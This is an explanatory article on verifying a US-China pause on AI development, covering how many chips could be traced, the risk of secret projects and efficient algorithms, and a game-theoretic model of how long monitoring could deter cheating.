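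A supplement to the scenario estimates that a secret Chinese project could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the project starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. In the branch of the story that follows such a project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

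Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries could trace about 98.5% of all chips. Most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators could find most of the others through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. He argues that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems) and gain a decisive advantage. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox similarly put about 99% of AI computing power in large data centres that states could declare.

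The group thinks that other countries would very probably discover a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, though it is less sure without new technology. It expects that by 2040, lie detectors and better verification tools will provide much stronger assurance that no such project exists, but nobody has yet built a lie detector reliable enough for that job.

Tracing 98.5% of chips, leaving 1.5% untraced, would be a big improvement on the present. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for, which is about 5% of the total in their data. The two governments would have access to private records that outside researchers lack, so 98.5% is plausible, but no country has attempted such a search.

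A slow project could still be dangerous. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, it could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than the hypothetical danger level. The plan's argument is that declared projects would have far more computing power and stay well ahead of it. That lead would help more against hacking than against biological weapons.

Critics are more worried about a sudden improvement in methods. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If that happened, controlling 98.5% of the world's chips would help little. The reader wanted strict limits on sharing new AI research, but the plan would make much of it public.

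Defenders replied that the plan already includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress and relies on adding chips instead. One participant suggested that about 90% of past algorithmic progress depended on large-scale computation, which would make a breakthrough by a small laboratory unlikely. This is some reassurance about improvements to current methods, but much less about a new kind of algorithm, which is what the critic fears.

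Keeping an extremely efficient algorithm secret might not solve the problem either. If Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of the algorithm. Each could then run it in secret, and neither could check that the other wasn't doing so.

Ordinary progress leads to the same problem more slowly. Alexander accepts that once a university's computers can train dangerous AI, agreements between states that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. *Introducing Plan A* treats this as a reason to finish the plan's work within a few decades. The time is shorter in the hypothetical example. After 5.5 years of progress at recent rates, or 17 years at the slowed rates, a shipping container with 100 H100-equivalents could complete the dangerous run in 100 days.

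### Whether detection leaves time to respond

Finding a secret project helps only if other governments can act before it succeeds. If they needed 60 days to check the evidence, choose a response and carry it out, they would have to discover a 100-day training run within its first 40 days. Acting after the run had finished might be too late, since the owner could copy the model elsewhere.

Arms control specialists have long treated detecting a violation and responding to it as separate requirements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 US assessment of START nuclear treaty verification that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

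Gan applies the idea to an agreement between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both promise to stop improving their AI, but the follower might continue in secret. The response window is the time the leader has to discover this and restart its own work before the follower catches up. The numbers that follow come from an illustrative model and are not forecasts for the United States and China.

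At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to close its six-month gap. In the model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has fewer new ideas to copy as the gap closes and has to rely on its own slower research.

The window then shrinks even if both countries comply. They stop improving their models, but they keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that breaks the agreement later therefore starts with more computing power and needs less time to catch up.

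To find out how long cooperation could last, Gan compares the benefits of complying and cheating. Cooperation is worth 2.5 units to each country, an open race 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and both countries end up in the race. Let m be the average number of discoveries per month that monitoring would produce, and w the response window in months. The chance that a violation stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−m × w), so cheating doesn't pay if

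**3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w)) ≤ 2.5**

This requires m × w to be at least 0.383, or a 32% chance of discovery within the window. Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m units. Each country gains only 1.5 units from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, discoveries per month. The table shows how the required discovery rate rises past that limit.

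| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Can cooperation continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The shortest window that both countries would find worth protecting is 6.89 months, and the actual window falls below that at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost them more than the agreement is worth.

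Deterrence in this sense is much weaker than reliable detection. With a 32% chance of discovery, 68% of attempts would succeed, even though cheating wouldn't benefit a country on average. A 90% chance of discovery within the initial 12-month window would take 0.19 discoveries per month, more than three times what either country would pay for. An agreement could therefore be stable in Gan's model even if its monitoring fell far short of the 90% standard that defines the minimum detectable run.

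The date of month 18.9 depends heavily on the assumptions:

- If the leader needs two months to restart its work, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.
- If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, it also ends at month 10.9.
- If monitoring costs half as much, it can last until month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries won't agree in the first place.
- If both countries do the same amount of safety research and can verify it, the agreement becomes more valuable to them and can last until month 25.5.
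- If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost no agreement is possible.

Gan chose the values of cooperation, racing and cheating for illustration, and writes that there is no evidence on which to base some of the numbers behind them. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, the general result that the window shrinks is more secure than any of the dates. An agreement that also stopped that growth would remove the cause of the shrinking.

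The model keeps the cost of monitoring constant, which is probably optimistic if smaller training runs are becoming dangerous. As hidden sites get smaller, finding each one should take more inspections, informants or analysts. Doubling the cost is enough to prevent an agreement, so cooperation could fail at the point where hidden sites become too hard to find.

On the other hand, Gan's violator resumes its entire national programme, and a project confined to hidden chips would move more slowly. The model assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power. In *AI 2040*, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, 200 times as many as the hidden project has. By the square-root rule, the project would work at about a fourteenth of their speed, not counting any ideas that leaked from declared laboratories. That would lengthen the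 response window considerably, though the project would still move much faster than if its speed were proportional to its number of chips.

A follower that overtakes the leader by cheating may not stay ahead. In one version of Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it, for instance in a military confrontation.

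A fixed deadline for detecting violations would therefore become inadequate during a long pause. Suppose the agreement gave monitors 12 months, the initial response window, to find any violation. If the follower began to cheat in month 12, it would catch up 8.6 months later, but monitors could take ten months to discover the cheating and still meet the deadline. To avoid this, Gan suggests shortening the deadline as the pause continues, scheduling an earlier restart or adding other safeguards. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts about five years, so the monitors would have to become much faster or much cheaper during that time.
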